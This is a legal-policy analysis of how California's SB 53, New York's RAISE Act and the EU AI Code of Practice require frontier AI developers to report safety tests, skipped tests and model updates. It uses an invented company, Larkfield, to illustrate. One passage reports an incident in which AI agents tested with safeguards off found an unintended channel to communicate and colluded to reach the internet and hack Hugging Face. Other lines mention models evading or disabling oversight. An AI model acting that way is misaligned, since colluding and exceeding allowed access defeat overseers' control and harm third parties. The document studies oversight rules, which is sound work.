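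With the specific framework, Larkfield would get into trouble if its system card included the ordinary sentence "we evaluated this model in accordance with our framework". That statement would be false, because the framework required a test that Larkfield did not run. It would also probably be material, since a reader deciding whether to trust the model would want to know that the test was skipped.

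The case is harder if the card describes the three completed tests but doesn't mention compliance. Larkfield would argue that it can't have made a misleading statement about the fourth area because it made no statement about it. The Attorney General would argue that a true account can mislead by omission, and that readers will assume a document headed "pre-release assessments under our framework" covers all of those assessments. The outcome would depend largely on the heading and on whether the card includes a conclusion such as "the model meets our standard for release".

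Larkfield's claim to have followed the vague framework is probably true, or at least defensible. But the company would still have to be careful about what it said on the risk itself. If the card stated that "testing found no sign of dangerous loss-of-control behaviour", readers would think Larkfield had looked for such behaviour, which would be misleading whatever the framework promised.

Larkfield's card gives the cyberattack score from the run with safeguards on but leaves out the score from the run with safeguards off, which was above the alarm level. If the specific framework applies the alarm level to the model without safeguards, a statement that the model "remained below our alarm level" is false. If the vague framework does not say which condition counts, the statement is literally true. It could still mislead, because many readers would conclude that the model lacked the ability,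 when the safeguards were blocking it. Larkfield could reduce this risk by labelling the published score "with safeguards on", so that a careful reader would know to ask for the score with safeguards off.

The good-faith exception mainly helps with honest mistakes and disputes about judgement. The people who wrote the card might have believed that the simulation was finished because an engineer had told them so. They would have acted in good faith, but whether their belief was reasonable would depend on whether anyone had checked the test records. Larkfield might also claim that it honestly took the model's good behaviour in the cyberattack test as evidence about loss of control. A court might accept that argument under the vague framework, but it would be much weaker under the specific one, which listed the two as separate tests.

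Under the ban, the safest course for a company with an incomplete set of tests is to say as little as possible about completeness, since it cannot misstate something it never mentions. A company that gives a full account takes on more legal risk than one that publishes only three short sections, although the exception should protect it if its account is honest and careful.

### Redactions

Developers may redact the documents they publish under section 22757.12 when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Under subdivision (f), the published version must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

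This does not help a reader notice that the loss-of-control test is missing, whichever framework Larkfield has, because there was no result to redact.

The higher cyberattack score did exist, so if Larkfield blacked it out in the card, it would have to state that it had removed a test result and explain why. But the law only requires a summary, so Larkfield could leave the score out and call this summarising, and readers would see no sign that anything was missing. The Attorney General could respond that a summary of a test's results has to include the result that crossed the alarm level, so leaving it out was an unmarked redaction. That argument is stronger if Larkfield specifically promised in its framework to run a test with safeguards off, because the missing score would then come from an assessment the framework required.

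Redactions to the framework may matter more. A company could reasonably hide the details of its biological tests to keep malicious readers from learning from them. If Larkfield blacked out its list of four test areas, outsiders could no longer compare the list with the system card. But they would know that a list existed, and Larkfield would have to keep the original, which investigators could seek. With the vague framework, Larkfield hides its plans just as well and has no redactions to explain, because there is no list to black out.

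The five-year rule is the only record-keeping duty in the section. It does not cover tests that a developer ran but never wrote about, or its reasons for cancelling a test. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires Signatories to keep for ten years a description of the evaluations they conducted.

SB 53 also lets some tests go unreported because it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal laboratory tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons under a contract that barred the developer from mentioning the test, the developer could probably omit the test without marking a redaction.

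### Confidential summaries on internal use

Under both state laws, a company "deploys" a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company therefore never has to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. He gives the example of a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents with their usual safeguards off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to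 reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Subdivision (d) of California's law requires a large frontier developer to summarise for OES, the state's emergency services office, "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its models. The developer must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. It does not need OES's agreement to the schedule, and the text sets no limit on the interval except that the schedule be "reasonable". If a company chose a yearly schedule, it might have trained and used several models by the time OES read about the first.

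The act exempts these summaries from California's public records law and restricts access within the government to people with a specific need to know. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose internal-use assessments, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries. Developers submit them through an online portal. Cal OES's page about the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats the statutory duty but contains no rules on what a summary should include.

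This duty is broader than the public one in one respect. OES should receive a summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, while the transparency report covers only assessments conducted under the framework. If Larkfield's security team improvised a test of whether an internal model could disable its monitoring, and the test assessed a catastrophic risk, Larkfield would have to send OES a summary even if the framework did not mention such tests.

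But "any assessment" can also mean "whatever assessments there are, if any", in which case a company that made none would owe nothing. This literal reading is the better one, because the duty is to send a summary of an assessment, and that company would have nothing to summarise. One could argue that the regular schedule still requires the company to tell OES every three months that it had made no assessment. That would be a sensible rule, but neither the statute nor the OES page mentions such a report. If OES hears nothing from a company, it therefore cannot tell whether the company made no assessment or made one and failed to send the summary.

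The framework partly fills this gap. One of its ten topics is how the developer approaches "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If Larkfield promises a full assessment every quarter, skipping one violates the duty to follow the framework. OES could also notice the omission, since it would know from the public framework that a summary was due. If Larkfield promises only to "monitor internal use as appropriate", it could probably go a year with no formal assessment, send OES nothing, and still comply with the law.

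The statute also does not define "internal use". The agents in the July incident were being evaluated, and a developer might claim that testing a model is not using it. That reading would be strange, because the framework must cover models that escape oversight, but the question is unsettled.

### Where New York's text matches California's

The final text of the RAISE Act is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It became Chapter 96 of the state's 2026 laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Governor Hochul sought these amendments because she thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

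On testing, the two texts are nearly identical. Section 1421 of New York's law requires the same seven facts from every frontier developer and the same four summaries from large ones, again limited to assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's framework. It also lets developers publish this information in a system card. The ban on misleading statements, the good-faith exception, the redaction rules and the 30-day deadline for explaining a changed framework are the same in substance. New York does not require a list of skipped tests either, and most of the arguments about Larkfield would also apply there.

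### Where New York's text differs

New York requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten topics, while California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a New York State Senate web page from the bill's sponsors, lists the duty to describe safety plans in detail among the protections that go beyond California's.

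The difference could matter for a company with a vague framework. Larkfield's promise of "appropriate evaluations" might pass as a description of its approach in California, but it is probably not a detailed account of how Larkfield assesses dangerous capabilities, as New York requires. If Larkfield names its tests to comply with New York's rule, it also makes a promise that it must keep and that outsiders can compare with the system card. Most developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so readers in California would benefit too.

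The phrase "in detail" applies only to the framework, so the transparency report can still consist of summaries. A company could also describe its decision-making in detail without committing itself to any test, for example by explaining which committee decides what to evaluate and which factors it considers. Lawyers have a reason to advise this, since the company could break any specific promise it makes.

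New York's text omits two of California's clauses. One encourages but does not require disclosures in line with best practice, so without it developers in New York have one less argument that fuller reporting is voluntary. The other calls for the act to be interpreted liberally, and its omission helps developers because regulators can't cite it.

New York's rules on internal use are slightly tighter than California's, because a developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the agreement of the new office at DFS, the state's financial regulator. The office could refuse a yearly schedule, or agree to one only if the company promised to confirm when it had made no assessment. But the duty still covers "any assessment", so a company that made none can argue that it owes nothing. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul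 announces*, overstates the duty by writing that developers will have to file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks.

New York's office may also pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. California's list of reports that OES may pass on includes incident reports and employee reports, but not these summaries. Officials who could act on a worrying summary are therefore more likely to see it in New York. The public might also learn a little, because from 2028 the New York office must produce an annual report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, within limits such as trade secrets. OES's annual report covers only safety incidents.

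New York also exempts the summaries from its public records law, though the exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a requester could try to argue that it doesn't cover those reports.

### What DFS may add by rule

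The largest difference is in section 1429, which authorises the DFS office to adopt rules to implement the law. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. The section gives a few examples, such as information about the aftermath of a safety incident and a requirement to send frameworks to the office, but the words "including but not limited to" leave the list open. In California, OES may make rules only to let developers satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, and the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to some of the act's definitions.

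The DFS office could use this power to close the main gap in the statute. For example, it could require a large developer to list each assessment its framework promises, state whether it completed the assessment before deployment, and explain why if it did not. Larkfield would then have to disclose the missing simulation if it had the specific framework. Under the vague one, it would have no promised tests to list, so the rule would also need to set a minimum, such as one entry for each kind of catastrophic risk in the statute. The office could make the answers public or keep them confidential, because the section covers both reporting and publication.

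A developer might challenge such a rule in court. It could argue that the office may only "consider" additional requirements, but this argument is weak, because the sentence would have little purpose if the office could never adopt the requirements it considered. It could also argue that the legislature chose a list of four summaries that does not include skipped tests. This argument is stronger, because none of the examples in section 1429 is about evaluations, and a court might doubt that legislators who had just copied California's list meant to let an agency extend it. Still, the section expressly allows additional requirements, and a rule on skipped tests would fit the law's stated aim of giving the government and the public "timely and accurate information".

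Section 1428 may also give the office a way to ask about testing. Under that section, a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The listed contents are administrative, such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". Read broadly, that phrase would let the office require information about testing. A developer would argue that it covers only similar administrative details.

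By early December 2026, the press and law firms had not reported any DFS proposal on the content of safety reports. A formal proposal would appear in the State Register, New York's official bulletin of agency rules. The office, which DFS has named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is also very new. Spangler reports that Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September: Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he will oversee the law's introduction. In November, EconoTimes described DIGIT's work as registration and incident reporting. Unless the office acts very quickly, when developers start under the RAISE Act on 1 January, they will have only the statute to consult on what to report about their tests.

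Some legislators want more than the office could achieve by rule. At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026), it would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. They would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, and report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now depend heavily on what companies volunteer and what employees reveal, sometimes sacrificing their careers.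 An examiner with good access could discover a cancelled test even if no rule required the company to announce it. But access is often poor. Snyder said that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited information from the company.

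## Testing and audit duties removed during drafting

Lawmakers in New York and California considered much fuller duties to record, publish and audit safety tests than the ones they enacted. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required them to publish the limitations of their risk assessments and, from 2030, to hire auditors. Negotiators cut these duties before the laws reached their present form. Neither version expressly required a list of skipped tests, so the cuts do not prove that lawmakers considered and rejected one.

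### Test records in New York's first RAISE Act

The bill that the New York Senate passed on 12 June 2025, S6953-B, included a duty to keep test records. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the Assembly's version. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to record the "specific tests and test results" used in any assessment required by the act or the developer's own safety protocol. The records had to give "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and the developer had to keep them for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

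Larkfield, the invented company that promised four tests and ran three, would have had to keep detailed files on those three. The loss-of-control simulation would not have appeared in the files, because Larkfield never used it in an assessment. But the bill also required the protocol to describe the testing procedure in detail, so an investigator with both the protocol and the files could have noticed that the simulation was missing.

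It would have been hard to get both the protocol and the test records. The bill required developers to publish the protocol, with redactions, and to show the Attorney General a nearly complete copy on request. It gave nobody a similar right to see the test records, so the Attorney General would probably have needed a formal investigation or a lawsuit to get them. When the bill passed, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* described it as requiring companies to publish their protocols "and risk evaluations", but the text required them to publish only the protocols.

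An earlier print of the bill required much more of developers. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025), the A print appeared on 3 June and the B print replaced it on 9 June, three days before the vote. The A print, published by the New York State Senate, required test records for "any assessment" of the model, including assessments that the developer's protocol did not mention. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, which would have ruled out a vague promise of "appropriate evaluations".

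The A print also required a yearly independent audit. The auditor's report had to identify any instances of noncompliance, and the developer had to publish it with redactions. An auditor would probably have listed Larkfield's missing simulation as a failure to implement its protocol, and the public could then have read about it in the published report. No later version of the bill gave the public such a direct way to learn about a skipped test.

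The B print dropped the audit requirement, the specificity rule and a section protecting whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* quotes the office of Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, as saying the whistleblower section was cut because state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in it.

### What Governor Hochul changed, and why

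New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature promptly amends it, through what are called chapter amendments. Hochul used this process to replace nearly the whole RAISE Act. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators did not accept California's text. The two sides compromised on that text with some additions.

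The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the article passed in June and replaces it with one that has no equivalent of the test-records clause. The five-year rule on redacted material does not require developers to keep records that would let anyone repeat a test.

The June text may briefly have been in force. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect ninety days later, on 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment on 27 March. Unless another provision postponed it, the duty to keep test records applied for about a week, too short to have had any practical effect.

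The test-records clause was probably dropped because California's law did not have one. In the signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". That is a poor explanation for dropping the clause, which was one of the most specific duties in the bill, but it is a fair criticism of some of the June text. For example, the bill banned the deployment of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm without explaining how much risk was unreasonable.

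The industry wanted New York's law to match California's for its own sake. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology trade group, welcomed the signing of New York's law because similar laws would reduce "patchwork policy" and give companies clearer expectations across state lines. The New York Law Journal (2025) published a less favorable description, saying that New York's law "does not advance substantively further" than California's SB 53.

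The public did gain something from the exchange, because the new article requires public summaries of assessments and their results. The June bill did not require a transparency report, so Larkfield could have kept good private records and published nothing about its results.

The rule on misleading statements also became narrower in some ways and broader in others. The June bill prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. The final law does not mention omissions, and it adds the good-faith exception. But it no longer requires proof that the developer knew a statement was false, and it covers statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them.

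### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have regulated safety as well as disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the bill's requirements in a July 2025 analysis of SB 53. Before deploying a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, keep the results and take reasonable steps to add safeguards. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor. The public and the Attorney General would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have requested the full versions.

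Governor Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it covered models according to their size and cost, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. He did not object to disclosing tests, and he agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols. He appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their June 2025 report called for transparency about pre-release testing and for independent evaluation, an approach they summed up as "trust but verify".

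Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on that report. In July 2025 he agreed to committee amendments that produced the version with the most demanding testing rules. The table compares that version with the final text.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Results of any risk assessment under the protocol, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
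| Limitations | Any limitations in the assessments behind the decision to deploy | No equivalent |
| Danger thresholds | Whether the model reached one, and what the developer did about it | No separate item in the transparency report |
| Outside evaluators | Their time and extent of access, their independence and any constraints on them | The extent of their involvement |
| Internal use | Assessments published on the developer's website | Confidential summaries sent to OES |
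| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The July version would have revealed Larkfield's higher cyberattack score. If Larkfield's protocol set its alarm level as a threshold for the model without safeguards, the transparency report would have had to state that the model had reached it. Reaching such a threshold for the first time also counted as a critical safety incident, which the developer had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days.

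It is less clear whether Larkfield would have had to disclose the missing loss-of-control test. It would have had to publish "any limitations in the assessments" it used to decide on release. The natural reading is that basing the decision on three of the four promised tests is a limitation worth mentioning. Larkfield could reply that the clause covers weaknesses in assessments that exist, such as a small sample, and that a test nobody ran has no limitations. I think the first reading is better, since the clause was meant to let readers judge the decision to deploy. Even this version did not explicitly require a list of tests not run.

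From 2030, an auditor would have checked whether Larkfield had substantially complied with its protocol. The auditor would also have had to report any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check, so a vague promise would have attracted criticism. The public would still have learned little about Larkfield, because the company would have kept the full report. The Attorney General would have received only a "high-level summary" and published anonymised, aggregated information from it.

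The committee supported its case for audits with a mistake about New York's RAISE Act. In its analysis dated 16 July, it called the act's audit requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two bills, and treated the act's passage as a sign of how important audits might be. But the committee cited the A print, an earlier version of the act, and New York's legislature had removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

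### The arguments over disclosure in California

Supporters argued that developers know the most about the risks of their models and have reasons not to disclose them. The committee repeated the expert group's comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes cancer and hid it. The committee also compared self-assessment without independent oversight to letting students grade their own exams. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the new duties minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily.

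One opponent, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that detailed reports would help competitors and show malicious users where a model was weak. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to describing test procedures "in specific detail" because a developer might then have to keep using an outdated method named in its protocol. Others questioned whether there were enough qualified auditors, so the committee delayed the audits until 2030.

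The Chamber of Commerce coalition asked legislators to let developers use their existing model cards, with "only a high-level summary of evaluations" and of any third-party involvement. The amendments of 5 September came close to this by reducing the required results to summaries, accepting system cards and model cards, and requiring developers to disclose only the extent of third-party involvement. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". In its next letter, the coalition thanked legislators for the change to summaries but still opposed the bill unless it was amended further.

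The industry coalition wanted the ban on misleading statements to cover only intentional ones, or at least only intentional or reckless ones. Legislators instead added the good-faith exception, which does not protect careless statements. They also made explicit that a large developer must "comply with" its framework, where the July text had required it only to "write, implement" and publish one.

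Drafting cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for some less serious violations. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million, and a knowing violation without such a risk carried at most $100,000. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million per violation. If Larkfield knowingly skipped the simulation but the Attorney General could not show that this had created such a risk, its maximum penalty would be $1 million under the final law, compared with $100,000 under the July version. The final law also dropped a 30-day period in which developers could correct a first minor violation without paying a penalty.

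Anthropic supported the September version. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also preferred disclosure rules to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its support shows that a leading developer found the final duties workable, but is weak evidence about the July version, which would have required much more.

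### Outside evaluators in the EU's drafts

The EU's Code of Practice kept a form of the outside check that both states dropped. Its third draft, published in March 2025, called for independent external assessment before a model's release, with exceptions. The final Code kept both that duty and the rule that a company without an external evaluator must justify this to the AI Office. Independent experts wrote the drafts after the AI Act became law, so changes between drafts are weak evidence of what the European Parliament and the member states meant by "model evaluation" in Article 55 of the Act.

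### What the deletions can prove

When a legislature deletes a clause from a bill, American courts often infer that it did not intend the remaining words to have the same effect. The Attorney General therefore could not easily argue that a "summary" under SB 53 must include full results or every limitation of an assessment, because legislators replaced text that required those things. The same history weakens the argument that a proper summary must account for all the tests a developer promises in its framework.

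It can still be argued that a developer's account is misleading because of what it leaves out, even if everything in it is true. In New York, a company might respond that the June bill banned misleading "omissions" and the final law does not. But legislators replaced the whole article with wording modelled on California's, and there is no sign that anyone singled out that word for removal.

The drafting record is also less reliable than it looks. The California committee's September analysis says the transparency report includes "the results of any risk assessments", a phrase close to one in its July analysis, but the new text required only summaries. A court that relied on that description would get the law wrong. SB 1047 is even weaker evidence because it was a different bill, and the governor's reasons for vetoing it had little to do with reporting tests.

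The deletions matter most for what New York's new DFS office may require. If the office made developers keep replicable test records, they would object that the legislature had removed exactly that duty. The office would have a good answer, because the June bill gave no agency the power to add reporting requirements and the amendment that removed the test-record duty created that power. The New York State Senate lists the office and its rulemaking authority among the additions to California's model. Legislators may therefore have traded a fixed duty for a regulator that could impose a similar one later.

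## When an updated model needs new tests or a new report

After release, developers train their models further, connect them to new tools, rewrite their standing instructions and offer smaller or faster versions. The EU's Code calls for a full reassessment and an updated Model Report if a change materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model. Neither law defines the phrase, and each large developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides what qualifies. An update can therefore require a report to the AI Office but not one in California, and the same kind of update can require a public report from one company but not from another.

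### The test in Measure 7.6

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. It does not need proof that the model has become dangerous. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has come about that the company itself named in the report as one that would defeat its justification.
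- The model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed or will change materially.
- People use the model, or build it into other products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

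For the second ground, the Code mentions further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute. Post-training is any training after the large initial run, and inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce an answer. The last two grounds can apply even if the company has not changed the model. For example, if researchers publish a much better way to draw out hacking ability, scores from the old method may be too low, and a justification that relied on them may no longer hold.

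The Code lists a material change in capabilities as a ground in its own right, so a large gain in ability can count even if the model is still far from dangerous. A company that disputes this would do better to argue that the change was not material, since the Code does not define that word.

An updated report must be based on the full assessment process in Measure 1.2. The company identifies the risks again, analyses them with model evaluations, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". If an update taught the model a new programming language, the company might well be able to reuse its earlier biology results, but it would have to replace its cyberattack results. The Code does not expressly require the company to mark reused results. But the company must compare scores across model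 versions, which should help the AI Office see which tests the company ran on the new version. The company must also include a changelog explaining how and why the report has changed.

The deadline depends on what triggered the update. After an incident or a new discovery, the company has "a reasonable amount of time". If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers the update, it must finish the reassessment and the report before it puts the changed version on the market. It then has five business days from internal approval to give the report to the AI Office. The Code's option of sending an interim report first also applies to updates, so customers may use the new version for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results. The company must still have those results by release day.

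### The six-month update

Even if nothing has undermined the justification, a company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. This again requires the full assessment process. There are three exceptions:

- The model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
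- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially", so a company that adjusts its model every few weeks could seldom claim it. The phrase "and/or" leaves some doubt about whether the exception covers a model with the same capabilities but different tools. The rule's purpose suggests that it does not, since new tools can raise the risk as much as new capabilities can.

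The exception for an upcoming model spares companies from updating a report on a model that will soon be superseded. But the Code does not specify what happens if the launch is delayed. A company could expect to release a new model in three weeks, skip the update, and then delay the release by several months. The sensible reading is that the update becomes due once the company no longer expects to launch within a month.

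### Lighter tests and "similarly safe or safer" models

Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires companies to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated benchmarks. These need not meet the standards of rigour in Appendix 3. The company chooses the trigger points for running them, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a wider release to users. It must describe and justify the trigger points in its framework, so the AI Office can object if they are too far apart. If the results are worrying, the company has to test more broadly or deeply, or start a full assessment. A company that never ran these evaluations could miss evidence that a Model Report needed updating.

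The Code reduces several duties for similarly safe or safer models, which a company identifies by comparing them with a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2.1, the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full assessment process, with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the company's own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without having had a full assessment under the Code.

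Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the model under comparison, which the company checks separately for each risk:

- After identifying the risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
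- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. If the reference later loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

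A model that meets the conditions for a risk is exempt from the Code's rules on outside testing for that risk, both before and after release. The Code does not expressly waive the company's own evaluations under Measure 3.2, but the company can reduce that work, mainly by reusing earlier results. A model can therefore reach the market with little or no new outside testing, based on benchmarks that the company chose and ran itself, though the company has to justify this in the Model Report.

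### When a modified model is still the same model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, both before and after release. A new version therefore does not automatically need its own Model Report.

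According to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a provider's own modifications, such as fine-tuning, could have created a new model under an earlier draft. Under the final version, a company can fine-tune a model repeatedly and sell it under several names without creating a new model, so Measure 7.6 determines whether the company has to report again. A fresh pre-training run does start a new model, even if the result is weaker than the old one.

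Even under the broad definition, the Commission expects providers to assess risk continuously over a model's whole lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Code's glossary generally defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, but for comparisons under Appendix 2 the word means a single version. A company can therefore compare a new version with an old one and call the new one similarly safe, even though the Commission regards both as the same model.

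The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself, depending on whether the change reaches a threshold of one-third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out a weakness in this approach, reporting that institutions have quickly changed what openly available models can do by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. The same is presumably true when developers fine-tune their own models, which is a good reason for Measure 7.6 to focus on the effect of a change and ignore how much compute it used.

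### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", though it defines other terms such as "model" and "deploy". Instead, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they determine when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to explain their criteria.

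The text gives only a few clues to what the phrase means. The statute's definition of a frontier model includes the computing power used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer could argue from this that only changes to the trained model itself count as modifications, not new tools or longer thinking time. The Attorney General could reply that the statute defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include the software around the trained network. The act's official digest describes an older California law that requires documentation of training data for any "substantial modification" of a generative AI system. A court might look to that law for guidance, though it serves a different purpose.

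The rule on computing power covers one kind of gradual change. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations has not made a frontier model. If it later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold. The developer would then have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the result, most naturally because the result would be a new frontier model.

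New York adopted the same test. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the RAISE Act's transparency report mirrors California's, including the rule on substantially modified versions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that New York also copied the requirement that a framework cover how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. But New York requires this description to be "in detail", so a company that promised only to publish new reports "as appropriate" would have a weak case that it had complied. The DFS office might also be able to define "substantially modified" by rule.

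### The criteria companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. Its rules on updating a Model Report closely follow Measure 7.6, with some notable changes in wording.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Change in capabilities | A material change is a ground for an update | A material change "could be" a ground |
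| Change in use | Use or integrations "have changed or will change materially" | Use or integrations into OpenAI's systems "materially increase risk" |
| Six-month duty | Send the AI Office an updated report | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and/or affordances "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
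| Lighter-touch tests | Required at trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

Every change gives OpenAI more discretion. For example, OpenAI's wording would allow it to skip the six-month update if a model gained powerful new tools but its underlying abilities stayed the same, while the Code would probably require the update. This may not matter much in Europe, because OpenAI has signed the Code and the full framework it gives the AI Office could be stricter than the public summary.

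In California, though, this document is the framework itself, and it contains no test for "substantially modified". Its rule on updating reports applies only to models "subject to the EU AI Act". OpenAI could respond that the document treats California's transparency reports and the EU's Model Reports as the same thing, and that it lists "the release of an updated model" as a possible occasion for light tests of whether a report needs updating. But the document still doesn't say how large a change would require a new report, which the framework has to explain under the statute. The Attorney General would have a reasonable case that the framework is incomplete.

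Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on the scope and timing of its risk reports. But Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. The law requires Anthropic to follow that framework, so missing a deadline in the voluntary policy would not in itself violate that duty. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic wants companies to publish system cards at release and to have them "updated if models are substantially modified", but the proposal doesn't explain "substantially modified", a phrase also used in California's law.

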